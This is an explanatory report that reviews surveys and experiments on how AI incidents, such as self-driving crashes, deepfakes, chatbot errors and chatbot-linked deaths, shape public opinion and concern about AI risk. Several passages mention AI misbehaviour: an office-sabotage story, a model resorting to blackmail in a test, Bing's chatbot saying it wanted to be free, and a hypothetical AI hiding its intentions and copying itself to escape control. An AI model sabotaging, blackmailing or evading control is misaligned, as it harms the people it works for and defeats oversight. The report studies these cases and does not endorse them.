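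Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that these results are compatible if people think mathematics and physics draw on much the same ability but mathematics and literature do not. Readers of Wan's story might then expect chatbots to give bad advice about other drugs, and perhaps about the law, but conclude nothing about whether an AI system could break into a power company's computers.

Generalising can also make people too confident. Suppose a model answers questions on arithmetic and advanced calculus correctly but fails at basic calculus. Someone who has seen its correct answers may trust it with basic calculus too. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes had serious consequences, larger models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident.

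### Do foolish errors really matter more?

A more recent experiment casts doubt on the idea that people judge AI especially harshly for failing at easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

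Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid $0.25, but this difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16).

Difficulty may still matter despite this result. Given the margin of error, errors on easy diagrams could have lowered bids by about three cents more than other errors, which is half the effect of seeing five errors instead of one. Errors on easy diagrams also had a larger effect on what people said they expected of AI (*p* = 0.036), although the test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have missed the usual threshold. Among participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI, those who saw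 five errors bid significantly less if the errors were on easy diagrams, but Anthis and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

People may care less about whether an AI system fails as a human would than about whether they can see the pattern in its failures. People don't mind that a calculator can't hold a conversation, because they know what calculators are for. The pattern was easy to spot in this experiment, but Dewey's strange answers had no obvious pattern, which may be why they put people off more.

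The studies also measured different things. Dreyfuss and Raux found the effect of difficulty mainly in people's beliefs, while the main measure here was how much money people would risk. Someone might think less of a tool that fails at simple diagrams and still pay to use it on complicated ones.

### Unreliable or weak?

Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in a word could become more concerned about AI, concluding that it is too unreliable for companies to put in charge of hospitals or weapons. They could instead conclude that AI is too stupid to outwit the people who want to switch it off, and so doubt that it could ever escape human control.

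Participants in Longoni's study expected more errors from other algorithms after reading about one that had failed. In the mathematics experiment, people saw ChatGPT fail a problem and then judged its chances on one of the hardest problems in the set. They rated its chances lower if it had failed an easy problem than if it had failed a harder one, treating a simple mistake as a sign that the system lacked advanced abilities. The experiment only covered mathematics, though, and they might have reasoned differently about hacking or deception.

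An AI failure's effect on beliefs about losing control of AI could depend on how people imagine that loss happening. If they picture governments handing vital decisions to systems that nobody can correct in time, unreliable AI makes this more worrying. But a system that hides its intentions and copies itself to other computers would need to be very capable, so a foolish error makes that scenario harder to believe.

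The two conclusions can also cancel out. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will become capable of escaping human control, and a 25 per cent chance that it would escape if it could. The overall estimate is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. After reading about a foolish error, the reader lowers the first figure to 15 per cent. The reader also becomes less confident that developers can control their systems, and raises the second figure to 33 per cent. The overall estimate is still about 5 per cent.

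None of the experiments described here measured both beliefs. Longoni and colleagues asked about errors, Manoli and colleagues about immoral acts, and Dreyfuss and Raux about success at particular tasks. Hoes and Gilardi did separate capability from likelihood, but their headlines described AI's dangers rather than foolish mistakes.

To test this, researchers could give one group a story about a foolish error, another a story like that of the office saboteur, and a third no story. Everyone would then judge how often AI makes serious mistakes in important jobs, and whether an AI system could prevent its own shutdown if it tried. Sabotage takes some cunning, so the saboteur story should raise people's estimates of serious mistakes without making them think AI is less able to prevent a shutdown. The researchers would need to ask about AI in ten years as well as today, because people can think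 that current systems are foolish and still expect later ones to be formidable.

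## What have car crashes, deepfakes and chatbot harms done to opinion?

Americans became much more wary of self-driving cars after one killed a pedestrian in March 2018, although some of the change lasted only about a month. Experiments suggest that warnings about deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI) make people doubt genuine videos as well. The effect of chatbot harms is less clear, because these cases usually become public gradually and pollsters rarely survey people just before and after.

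| | Car crashes | Deepfakes | Chatbot harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 10 to 14 percentage points in two polls after the 2018 crashes | More uncertainty, and more doubt about genuine videos | No rise in general concern after one widely reported lawsuit |
| Spread | To self-driving cars in general, but apparently not to driverless trains | To genuine videos, with mixed results for trust in news | Unclear |
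| Duration | About a month for trust, longer for perceived safety | Unclear, because the main studies measured immediate reactions | Unclear |

None of this evidence tests whether an incident changed people's belief in an abstract risk, such as a loss of control over AI.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car on a public road. By chance, researchers had begun an online survey about two weeks earlier on how safe self-driving cars seem to people such as pedestrians and cyclists. It ran until 30 April, and 1,409 US adults took part.

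Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Failure*, used the survey as a natural experiment. After the crash that killed Herzberg, people had a worse general impression of self-driving cars, trusted them less, were less willing to accept them and thought them less safe. The first three measures were back at their earlier levels about a month later. Perceived safety was still lower when the survey closed, six weeks after the crash, so we don't know when it recovered.

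Perceived safety may have taken longer to recover because pedestrians can't choose whether to share the road with a self-driving car. Someone might get over their dislike of the technology and still feel nervous at a crossing. Alternatively, the crash may have taught people something specific about safety, while the other measures fell mostly in a passing reaction to sad news.

The survey can't separate the effect of Herzberg's death on opinion from the effects of what followed. Uber stopped testing its self-driving cars, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. On 23 March, a Tesla hit a highway barrier in California, killing its driver, and the company later confirmed that Autopilot had been on. Anyone who answered the survey in April could have been reacting to all of this. Different people also answered before and after Herzberg's death, although the researchers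 accounted for age, gender, education, place of residence and main means of transport.

YouTube comments followed a similar course. *YouTube AV 50K* (2018) used Google software to score comments about self-driving cars from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The scores peaked in February 2018, dropped sharply in March and rose again within a few months. Such software may count a sympathetic comment about a death as negative, so part of the drop could reflect what people were discussing rather than what they thought of the cars.

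### How large was the change?

Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) reports results from two national polls. In January 2018, 36 per cent of US adults thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers. By the start of April, 50 per cent did, and the share who considered them safer had fallen from 33 to 27 per cent.

The share of drivers who told AAA, an American motoring organisation, that they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in December 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018 (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). Fear rose most among millennials, from 49 to 64 per cent. Fewer of them had been afraid to begin with, so more of them could change their answer.

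To compare these changes with the effects in experiments, suppose that fear follows a bell curve and that people call themselves afraid once they pass a fixed point on it. A rise from 63 to 73 per cent is then a shift of 0.28 standard deviations (SD), and a rise from 36 to 50 per cent is a shift of 0.36 SD. When Blondé and Girandola left the most extreme studies out of their analysis, vivid messages moved attitudes by only 0.17 SD more than dull ones. A real crash also gives people new information, and they may hear about it every day for weeks.

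The public reacted much less to an earlier death. On 30 June 2016, news broke that a Tesla driver had died in a crash in May. The consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans in mid-July and compared their answers with a similar survey from six weeks earlier. Fortune (2016) reports that awareness of self-driving technology rose by about 10 percentage points, while interest fell by only about three. So a crash can make many people aware of a technology without putting most of them off it.

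### Fear of self-driving cars since 2017

AAA has repeated its question in most years since, which makes it possible to see how the 2018 increase compares with later changes.

| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The share of drivers who were afraid rose 10 points after the Tempe crash, but it had fallen 15 points during 2017, so fewer drivers were afraid in April 2018 than at the start of 2017. No similarly famous incident seems to explain the earlier fall. The December figure may have been unusually low by chance, in which case part of the later rise would have happened without the crash.

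About a year after Herzberg's death, 71 per cent of people in AAA's survey were still afraid to ride in self-driving cars, according to *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars*. Tapiro and colleagues found that general impressions had recovered quickly but perceived safety had not recovered, and AAA's question is closer to perceived safety. The results may also differ because AAA surveyed drivers, who may have worried more about giving up control of the car than about crossing the road.

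The largest rise in the table came between 2022 and 2023. CBT News reports that AAA's head of automotive research had not expected it, but thought it understandable after several prominent crashes in which people relied too much on existing driver-assistance systems. CBT News also mentions the crash of a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023, but that can't explain the rise, because AAA carried out its 2023 survey months earlier.

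Drivers' fear of self-driving cars has declined since 2018, but their trust has not increased. In April 2018, 20 per cent of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 7 per cent were unsure. In 2024, 9 per cent said they would trust one and about a quarter were unsure. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that the share who would trust one rose to 13 per cent in 2025. The growth in unsure answers may partly reflect a change in how AAA offered that option, which makes the decline in fear less certain.

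Polls from 2026 asked different questions but still found widespread unease. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of US adults told Pew in February that they would feel uncomfortable riding in one. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* (2026), Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy. The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco happened in the United States, so a notorious crash nearby can't be the only reason people distrust the cars.

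### The Cruise crash and later robotaxi incidents

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and dragged her about 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that the car had begun to move again almost at once, before Cruise's remote staff could assess what had happened. Cruise did not volunteer that the car had dragged her. The company later lost many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

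Fear of self-driving cars did not clearly rise again after the Cruise crash, which suggests that shocking crashes do not all have the same effect. AAA's first survey after the crash found 66 per cent of drivers afraid, which Jalopnik's *91 Percent Of Drivers Don't Trust Self-Driving Cars* describes as little changed from the year before. The headline's 91 per cent also includes people who were unsure.

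YouGov's figures don't show a lasting rise either. About three weeks before the crash, YouGov surveyed 1,500 US adults. Worry was common at every age, but 45 per cent of people aged 65 or over were "very worried", compared with 19 per cent of those under 30. The Hill's *Americans more likely to embrace driverless cars, but still skeptical* reports that 70 per cent of Americans had concerns about driverless cars in late 2024, down 5 points from the earlier survey. The later poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the fall may not be real.

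AAA surveyed people about three months after the crash and YouGov more than a year after, so both would have missed a reaction if opinion had dropped and recovered within a month, as trust did after Tempe. The Cruise crash may also have had less effect because the pedestrian survived, because a human driver hit her first or because many Americans already distrusted self-driving cars.

Most recent complaints about robotaxis concern smaller problems than serious crashes. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has data showing that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation, which found that the cars get in the way of emergency services and have close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. People who follow such stories may come to see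 robotaxis as a nuisance without thinking that they kill more people than human drivers do.

Headlines can also link a robotaxi to a death it may have done little to cause. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. CBS News' headline, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), names Waymo but calls the first vehicle just a "car". A reader who remembers only that a man died in a crash involving a Waymo could think worse of robotaxis than the facts support.

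People can also think worse of a company and still become more willing to use its service. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo declined during 2026, while more of them would consider using it. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) likewise reports that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars but are not ready to give up driving completely. A poll that measured only impressions could therefore wrongly suggest that incidents were making people less willing to use the service.

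An uneventful ride is a concrete example too. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not. The ride may have reassured some of them, but people who were already comfortable were also more likely to take one. Only 5 per cent of Americans had ridden in a driverless car, so most had to rely on what they had heard or read.

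### Did distrust spread beyond the cars?

Uber's crash seems to have damaged the reputation of other companies' self-driving cars. The AAA and Morning Consult polls covered self-driving cars in general, and both recorded a clear change. We would expect this from the experiments on algorithmic transference.

Tweets shifted in the same direction, but they are harder to interpret. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the March 2018 crashes. The share of negative tweets rose from 14 to 46 per cent among those about self-driving or autonomous technology, but only from 19 to 30 per cent among those about Uber.

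This doesn't necessarily mean that people blamed the technology more than the company. Many tweets about Uber would have been about ordinary taxi rides, unrelated to the crash. Suppose only one in ten was about self-driving. Even if all the self-driving tweets turned negative, the share of negative tweets about Uber could rise by no more than 10 percentage points. Most tweets about self-driving cars, by contrast, could have been about the crash.

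The public also seems to treat different kinds of car automation as the same. Uber was testing a car meant to drive itself, while Tesla's Autopilot helps a driver who must stay in control. Amitai Bin-Nun, who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that people often "just lumped together" the two crashes. At the time, 60 per cent of adults had heard something about the Uber crash and 40 per cent about the Tesla one.

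AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on yearly national surveys of about 2,000 drivers each. Trust rose in systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, such as Autopilot, but fell in systems that need no driver. Crashes alone don't seem to explain this difference, because trust in supervised systems rose despite the deaths linked to Autopilot. Drivers may value being able to take over, or they may have grown used to such systems in their own cars.

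The foundation also asked how comfortable drivers would be with vehicles that could drive themselves anywhere at any time. Comfort declined for private cars, rental cars, robotaxis and buses, but increased for trains and subways. This suggests drivers did not become more afraid of automation in general. They may think, reasonably, that trains are easier to automate because they run on tracks.

The foundation suggests that news coverage helps explain the distrust of driverless cars. Reporters have described incidents such as robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through active police scenes. But the foundation did not test this explanation by comparing people who had seen this news with people who had not. It also left out people who said they did not understand automated driving, who may have reacted differently.

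To see whether distrust had spread beyond transport, we would need to compare opinions of several kinds of AI before and after a crash. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues came closest in *Adopting AI* (2023). They asked 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 how much they supported four uses of autonomous technology, from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive).

| Use of autonomous technology | Support in 2018 | Support in 2020 |
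|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

Both surveys took place around the November elections, so even the first came nearly eight months after Tempe. Nobody had asked these questions before the crash, so we can't tell whether it lowered support for surgery or weapons. Between the two surveys, support for vehicles stayed about the same and support for the other three uses fell. If distrust of cars had spread to other machines and then faded as people forgot the crash, support for all four uses should have risen. Support for vehicles may still have been recovering from Tempe, if the recovery offset whatever reduced support for the other uses. But a pandemic and two years of other news came between the surveys, and these could also have changed opinion.

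The results suggest that people form separate opinions about different uses of AI. People who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic were much more likely to support self-driving vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues thought this was because these riders were already used to letting someone else drive. A fatal crash might therefore make people doubt driverless taxis without changing their minds about robot surgeons, or about the risk of losing control of AI, which resembles a car crash even less.

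### Deepfakes and trust in video

Unlike a car crash, a deepfake can harm public opinion by giving people a reason to doubt the evidence they use to judge everything else. Researchers have mostly studied this distrust of media, which is different from fear of AI. Someone can stop believing videos on social media and still think that AI systems will always do what people tell them.

In one of the best-known early experiments, published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom a deepfake in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele supplied the voice. Some people watched short clips that did not disclose that the video was fake, and others watched the full version, in which Peele reveals it.

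Only about one in six people who saw the misleading clips believed that Obama had made the insult. More than a third were unsure, compared with just over a quarter of those who saw the full video. People who felt more uncertain reported less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes may do more harm by confusing people than by fooling them. But they did not randomly assign people to feel uncertain, and people who already distrusted such news may have been quicker to doubt the video.

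Warnings can create distrust too. In two survey experiments reported in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings made people more likely to say that a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not help them spot fakes.

A warning about deepfakes can make people more suspicious of videos without improving their judgment. Suppose that people without a warning call 60 per cent of fake videos fake, and 20 per cent of real ones. After a warning, those figures rise to 70 and 30 per cent. People catch more fakes, but the gap between the two figures is still 40 points, so they are no better at telling fakes from real videos. If most of the videos they see are real, they will make more mistakes overall.

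Politicians can exploit this suspicion by calling genuine evidence fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans and published the results in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. Participants read about real political scandals, along with fictional responses from the politicians involved. Politicians kept more support when they called a written report misinformation, but the claim mostly didn't help them when the evidence was video. These claims did not reduce general trust in the media.

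Their results suggest that distrust spreads less readily than Vaccari and Chadwick's imply. But the British participants watched a fake and may have had trouble working out what it was, while the Americans read a politician's claim that something was fake. A person can reject one politician's excuse without becoming less sure that they can recognise a genuine video.

In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt, although the researchers had warned them that the video was fake. General warnings about deepfakes also seem to make some people doubt genuine videos.

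All of these studies measured reactions soon after people saw or read the material, so they provide little evidence about what happens to someone who encounters deepfakes for years, as many social media users now do. Such a person might become permanently suspicious, or might learn which sources to trust and stop worrying about the rest.

The studies' questions were also about particular videos, news or politicians, and none measured belief in a loss of control over AI or in human extinction. Fear of deepfakes could even draw attention away from these risks. Someone who makes a deepfake uses AI to deceive other people, and the AI does what that person wants. A voter angry about a faked speech may want tougher laws against people who make such videos, but have no view on whether AI systems could pursue their own goals.

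### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both families alleged that the chatbots had contributed to their sons' deaths.

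As with Bowen Wan's death, these cases became widely known only months later, through lawsuits, which makes a study like the one around the Tempe crash difficult. After the lawsuits, OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. These changes might have reassured some parents and convinced others that the danger was serious.

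Pew regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison for Setzer's case. In August 2024, two months before his mother's lawsuit, 51 per cent said they were more concerned. In June 2025, 50 per cent did. The lawsuit therefore had no visible lasting effect on general concern about AI.

The case could still have strongly affected the people who knew about it. If 30 per cent of adults had heard of it, and it made one in twenty of them more concerned than excited, the national figure would rise by only 1.5 points. Two surveys of about 5,000 people each could not reliably detect a change that small. The case might also have made parents more worried about their children using chatbots, which Pew's question doesn't measure.

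Use of these services remained common. Common Sense Media, an organisation that advises families on technology, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in April and May 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion at least once. About a third of those who had used one said it had done or said something that made them uncomfortable. The survey had no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell whether news of Setzer's case deterred some teenagers from using AI companions.

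California's new law on companion chatbots is weak evidence that public opinion changed. Politicians may have passed it because voters demanded it, because bereaved parents campaigned effectively, or because protecting children is always popular. The law also has little to do with the abstract risks.

### Chatbot outbursts

Some widely reported chatbot failures seem closer to the fear of losing control of AI. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to be free. Readers didn't need to imagine a new kind of AI to see a connection with films about rebellious machines, although a chatbot can produce such sentences without being able to act on them or intending to.

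The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. The Bing chatbot's outburst may have added to the rise, or most people may never have heard of it. Other possible causes are the release of ChatGPT, only weeks before the first survey, and a public warning about extinction from AI by hundreds of researchers and executives in May 2023.

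Pew's June 2025 survey came before the next well-known chatbot incident, in July, when Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Adolf Hitler. Some people may have blamed Musk, others may have worried about hate speech, and others may have concluded that companies can't predict what their own systems will do. Only the last reaction has much to do with losing control of AI, and a survey question about general concern would not distinguish it from the other two.

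Researchers rarely ask the public about the more distant risks. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviews 251 studies of attitudes to AI published up to early 2025 and finds that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work, is almost absent from them. Only about 12 per cent of the studies used survey experiments, so there is little evidence about what causes most worries, even the common ones.

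Companies already have better tools for following reactions to an incident. YouGov tracks brands' reputations every day, so it would detect a drop that lasted only a week. Researchers could use the same method to ask a few hundred people a day whether they trust ChatGPT, whether they trust other chatbots, whether children should be able to use chatbots, and how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. They would then have answers from the day before the next lawsuit or outburst became public and from each week afterward.

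## Does hearing about present harms change concern about extinction, or the reverse?

Researchers have mostly tested whether warnings of catastrophe change concern about present harms. People who read such warnings came to see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. Much less is known about how stories of present harm affect beliefs about extinction. Someone who reads about Bowen Wan's death might worry more about extinction from AI, or might decide that talk of extinction distracts from deaths like hers.

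### The distraction hypothesis

In June 2023, a month after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a warning about extinction from AI, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI already posed. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that focusing on existential risk takes attention and resources away from immediate harms.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of the hypothesis that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* that the idea of existential threats "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The philosopher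 David Thorstad argued that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which eases the pressure on them to fix the harms they already cause. The hypothesis also has supporters inside the industry, such as Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, who said that current problems deserved people's full attention.

A survey experiment can test these claims when they are about what happens in a person's mind, but not when they are about what governments, companies and funders do.

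The opposing view is that worries about AI rise together. A warning about extinction might make people trust AI companies less, and so worry more about bias and fraud too. Some survey evidence supports this view. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned about misinformation and weak regulation.

But this pattern could exist even if the distraction hypothesis were true. Suppose an anxious person rates their concern about both extinction and misinformation at 8 out of 10, and a relaxed person rates both at 3. Each then reads a warning about extinction, raises that rating by one point and lowers the other by one. The anxious person is now at 9 and 7, and the relaxed person at 4 and 2. The anxious person is still more worried about both risks, even though the warning distracted both people from misinformation,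 so only an experiment can show what effect the warning has.

### Testing the hypothesis with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments on this question between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

Each participant read five headlines with their opening lines, except those in the control group, who read none. One group read only about existential risks, another only about immediate risks and a third only about AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in subject.

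Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. If all 24 predictions in the third experiment were false, for example, about one would still pass the usual 5 per cent threshold (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). They therefore also report p-values *adjusted* for the number of tests, which is a stricter standard. The table shows how people who read existential headlines differed from the control group.

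| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | < 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
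| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Severity of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | < 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was clear on the five-point scale in both experiments that used it, but weaker on the ten-point scale, where it was not statistically significant after the adjustment. The article's abstract refers to increased "concerns for catastrophic risks", but the figures in its text cover how capable people thought AI was, with no matching figures for how likely or severe they thought a catastrophe would be.

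Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are increases, which fits the view that worries rise together better than the view that one worry distracts from another. But most of these increases are too uncertain to be strong evidence. Only the one from the first experiment remained statistically significant after the adjustment, and that experiment used the question that mixed capability with likelihood.

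### The drop in severity

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risks thought immediate risks would have less impact. The drop was 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). It fits the distraction hypothesis. Deepfakes may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, even if they think deepfakes are as common as before.

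The larger third experiment did not find the drop again. The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the experiments may be part of the reason. Half of the participants in the second experiment were British, and every participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Those in the third were all American and rated every statement. Someone who rates many harms in a row may compare them with each other and think less about the headlines. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

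In the third experiment, any distraction could have lowered participants' ratings of the capability, likelihood or severity of immediate risks by no more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales. This limit is based on 95 per cent margins of error calculated from the p-values.

The critics are worried about priorities, however, and people can rate two risks equally highly without giving them equal priority. A voter could give both bias and extinction 9 out of 10 and then write to a politician only about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank problems and to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article is mostly about the ratings. Hoes is suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

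### What it means that the risks load on separate factors

Hoes and Gilardi also used *factor analysis*, which finds sets of answers that rise and fall together from person to person. Each set suggests an underlying attitude, called a *factor*. Answers about existential risks and answers about immediate risks were closely related to different factors.

Suppose people's ratings of two existential risks correlate at 0.7, as do their ratings of two immediate risks, while ratings of an existential risk and an immediate risk correlate at 0.4. A factor analysis would probably find two factors, because ratings correlate more strongly within each pair than across pairs. But the two factors would still be positively related, so people who worried more about extinction would also tend to worry more about bias.

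The finding shows that people's concern about deepfakes and job losses is a poor guide to their concern about extinction. It does not show that the two concerns compete, or that changing one leaves the other unchanged.

### From present harms to extinction

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could also show whether headlines about immediate harms change beliefs about existential risk, since one group read only such headlines and then rated both kinds of risk. We have no estimate of that effect. The article's text doesn't give one, although a chart shows each group's average ratings in the third experiment and the researchers have put their data in a public archive.

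Results on how extinction warnings affect concern about present harms can't show how hearing about present harms affects concern about extinction. A warning about extinction implies that AI will be extremely powerful, and a very powerful system could presumably also spread misinformation. A headline about a biased hiring program doesn't imply that AI will be powerful. Like a foolish error, it could make AI look either incapable or unsafe.

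Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen came a little closer to testing this in a survey experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, they gave 877 US adults a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks in everyday areas such as jobs, health care, surveillance and schools. It warned, for example, that students might stop learning to write. Another 829 people read an article on AI's benefits in the same areas, and a control group of 1,330 read only a short definition of AI.

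People who read about the risks expected AI to have a worse effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life than the control group did, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. Their support for developing AI further was 0.67 points lower, and their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. They also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the potential problems before releasing more AI. The article also made them slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates.

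So an article mostly about everyday harms can make people more cautious about AI in general, but Palm and colleagues did not ask about extinction or loss of control. The groups may also have differed from the start, because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so people who would have skimmed one stayed in.

The negative article had a much larger effect than the one-sentence texts in an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. The negative sentence included the claim that AI "could spell the end of humanity", yet 55 per cent of the people who read it supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read neither text. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. A bare mention of extinction evidently has little effect on people's general support for AI, though the experiment did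 not measure whether they found extinction more likely.

Search data suggest that news of one death may have led some people to look up AI extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI suicide". Both rose in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death, though searches for "AI suicide" rose far more. The researchers treat the smaller rise as a side effect of interest in the suicide story. But OpenAI also released a major new model, GPT-5, that month, which could explain the rise in extinction searches. People may also search for an idea because they think it absurd, so more searches may not mean more concern.

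### Longer warnings about catastrophe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave one group seven or eight pages to read, compared with five headlines, which take a minute or two. The group consisted of 97 Americans without a background in computing. They read excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic report on a test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. They answered questions about AI before and after reading.

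Hou and colleagues judged the changes with *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data, if there was a change) / P(data, if there was no change)

A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more likely if people's views changed than if they didn't. A factor of 0.1 means the data are ten times more likely if views didn't change. The researchers treated anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The main advantage of this method is that it can distinguish evidence that nothing changed from a lack of evidence, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

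The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's impact on society, which became more negative, and 37 for confidence that testing can make AI safe, which fell. It was 0.68 for fear of losing control of AI. Someone who initially thought a change and no change equally likely would end up 97 per cent sure that confidence in testing had changed, since 37/(37 + 1) is about 0.97. They would put the chance that fear of losing control had changed at about 40 per cent, only slightly below their initial 50 per cent.

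A large Bayes factor means strong evidence of a change, but the change can be modest. Views of AI's social impact moved by 0.40 points on a five-point scale.

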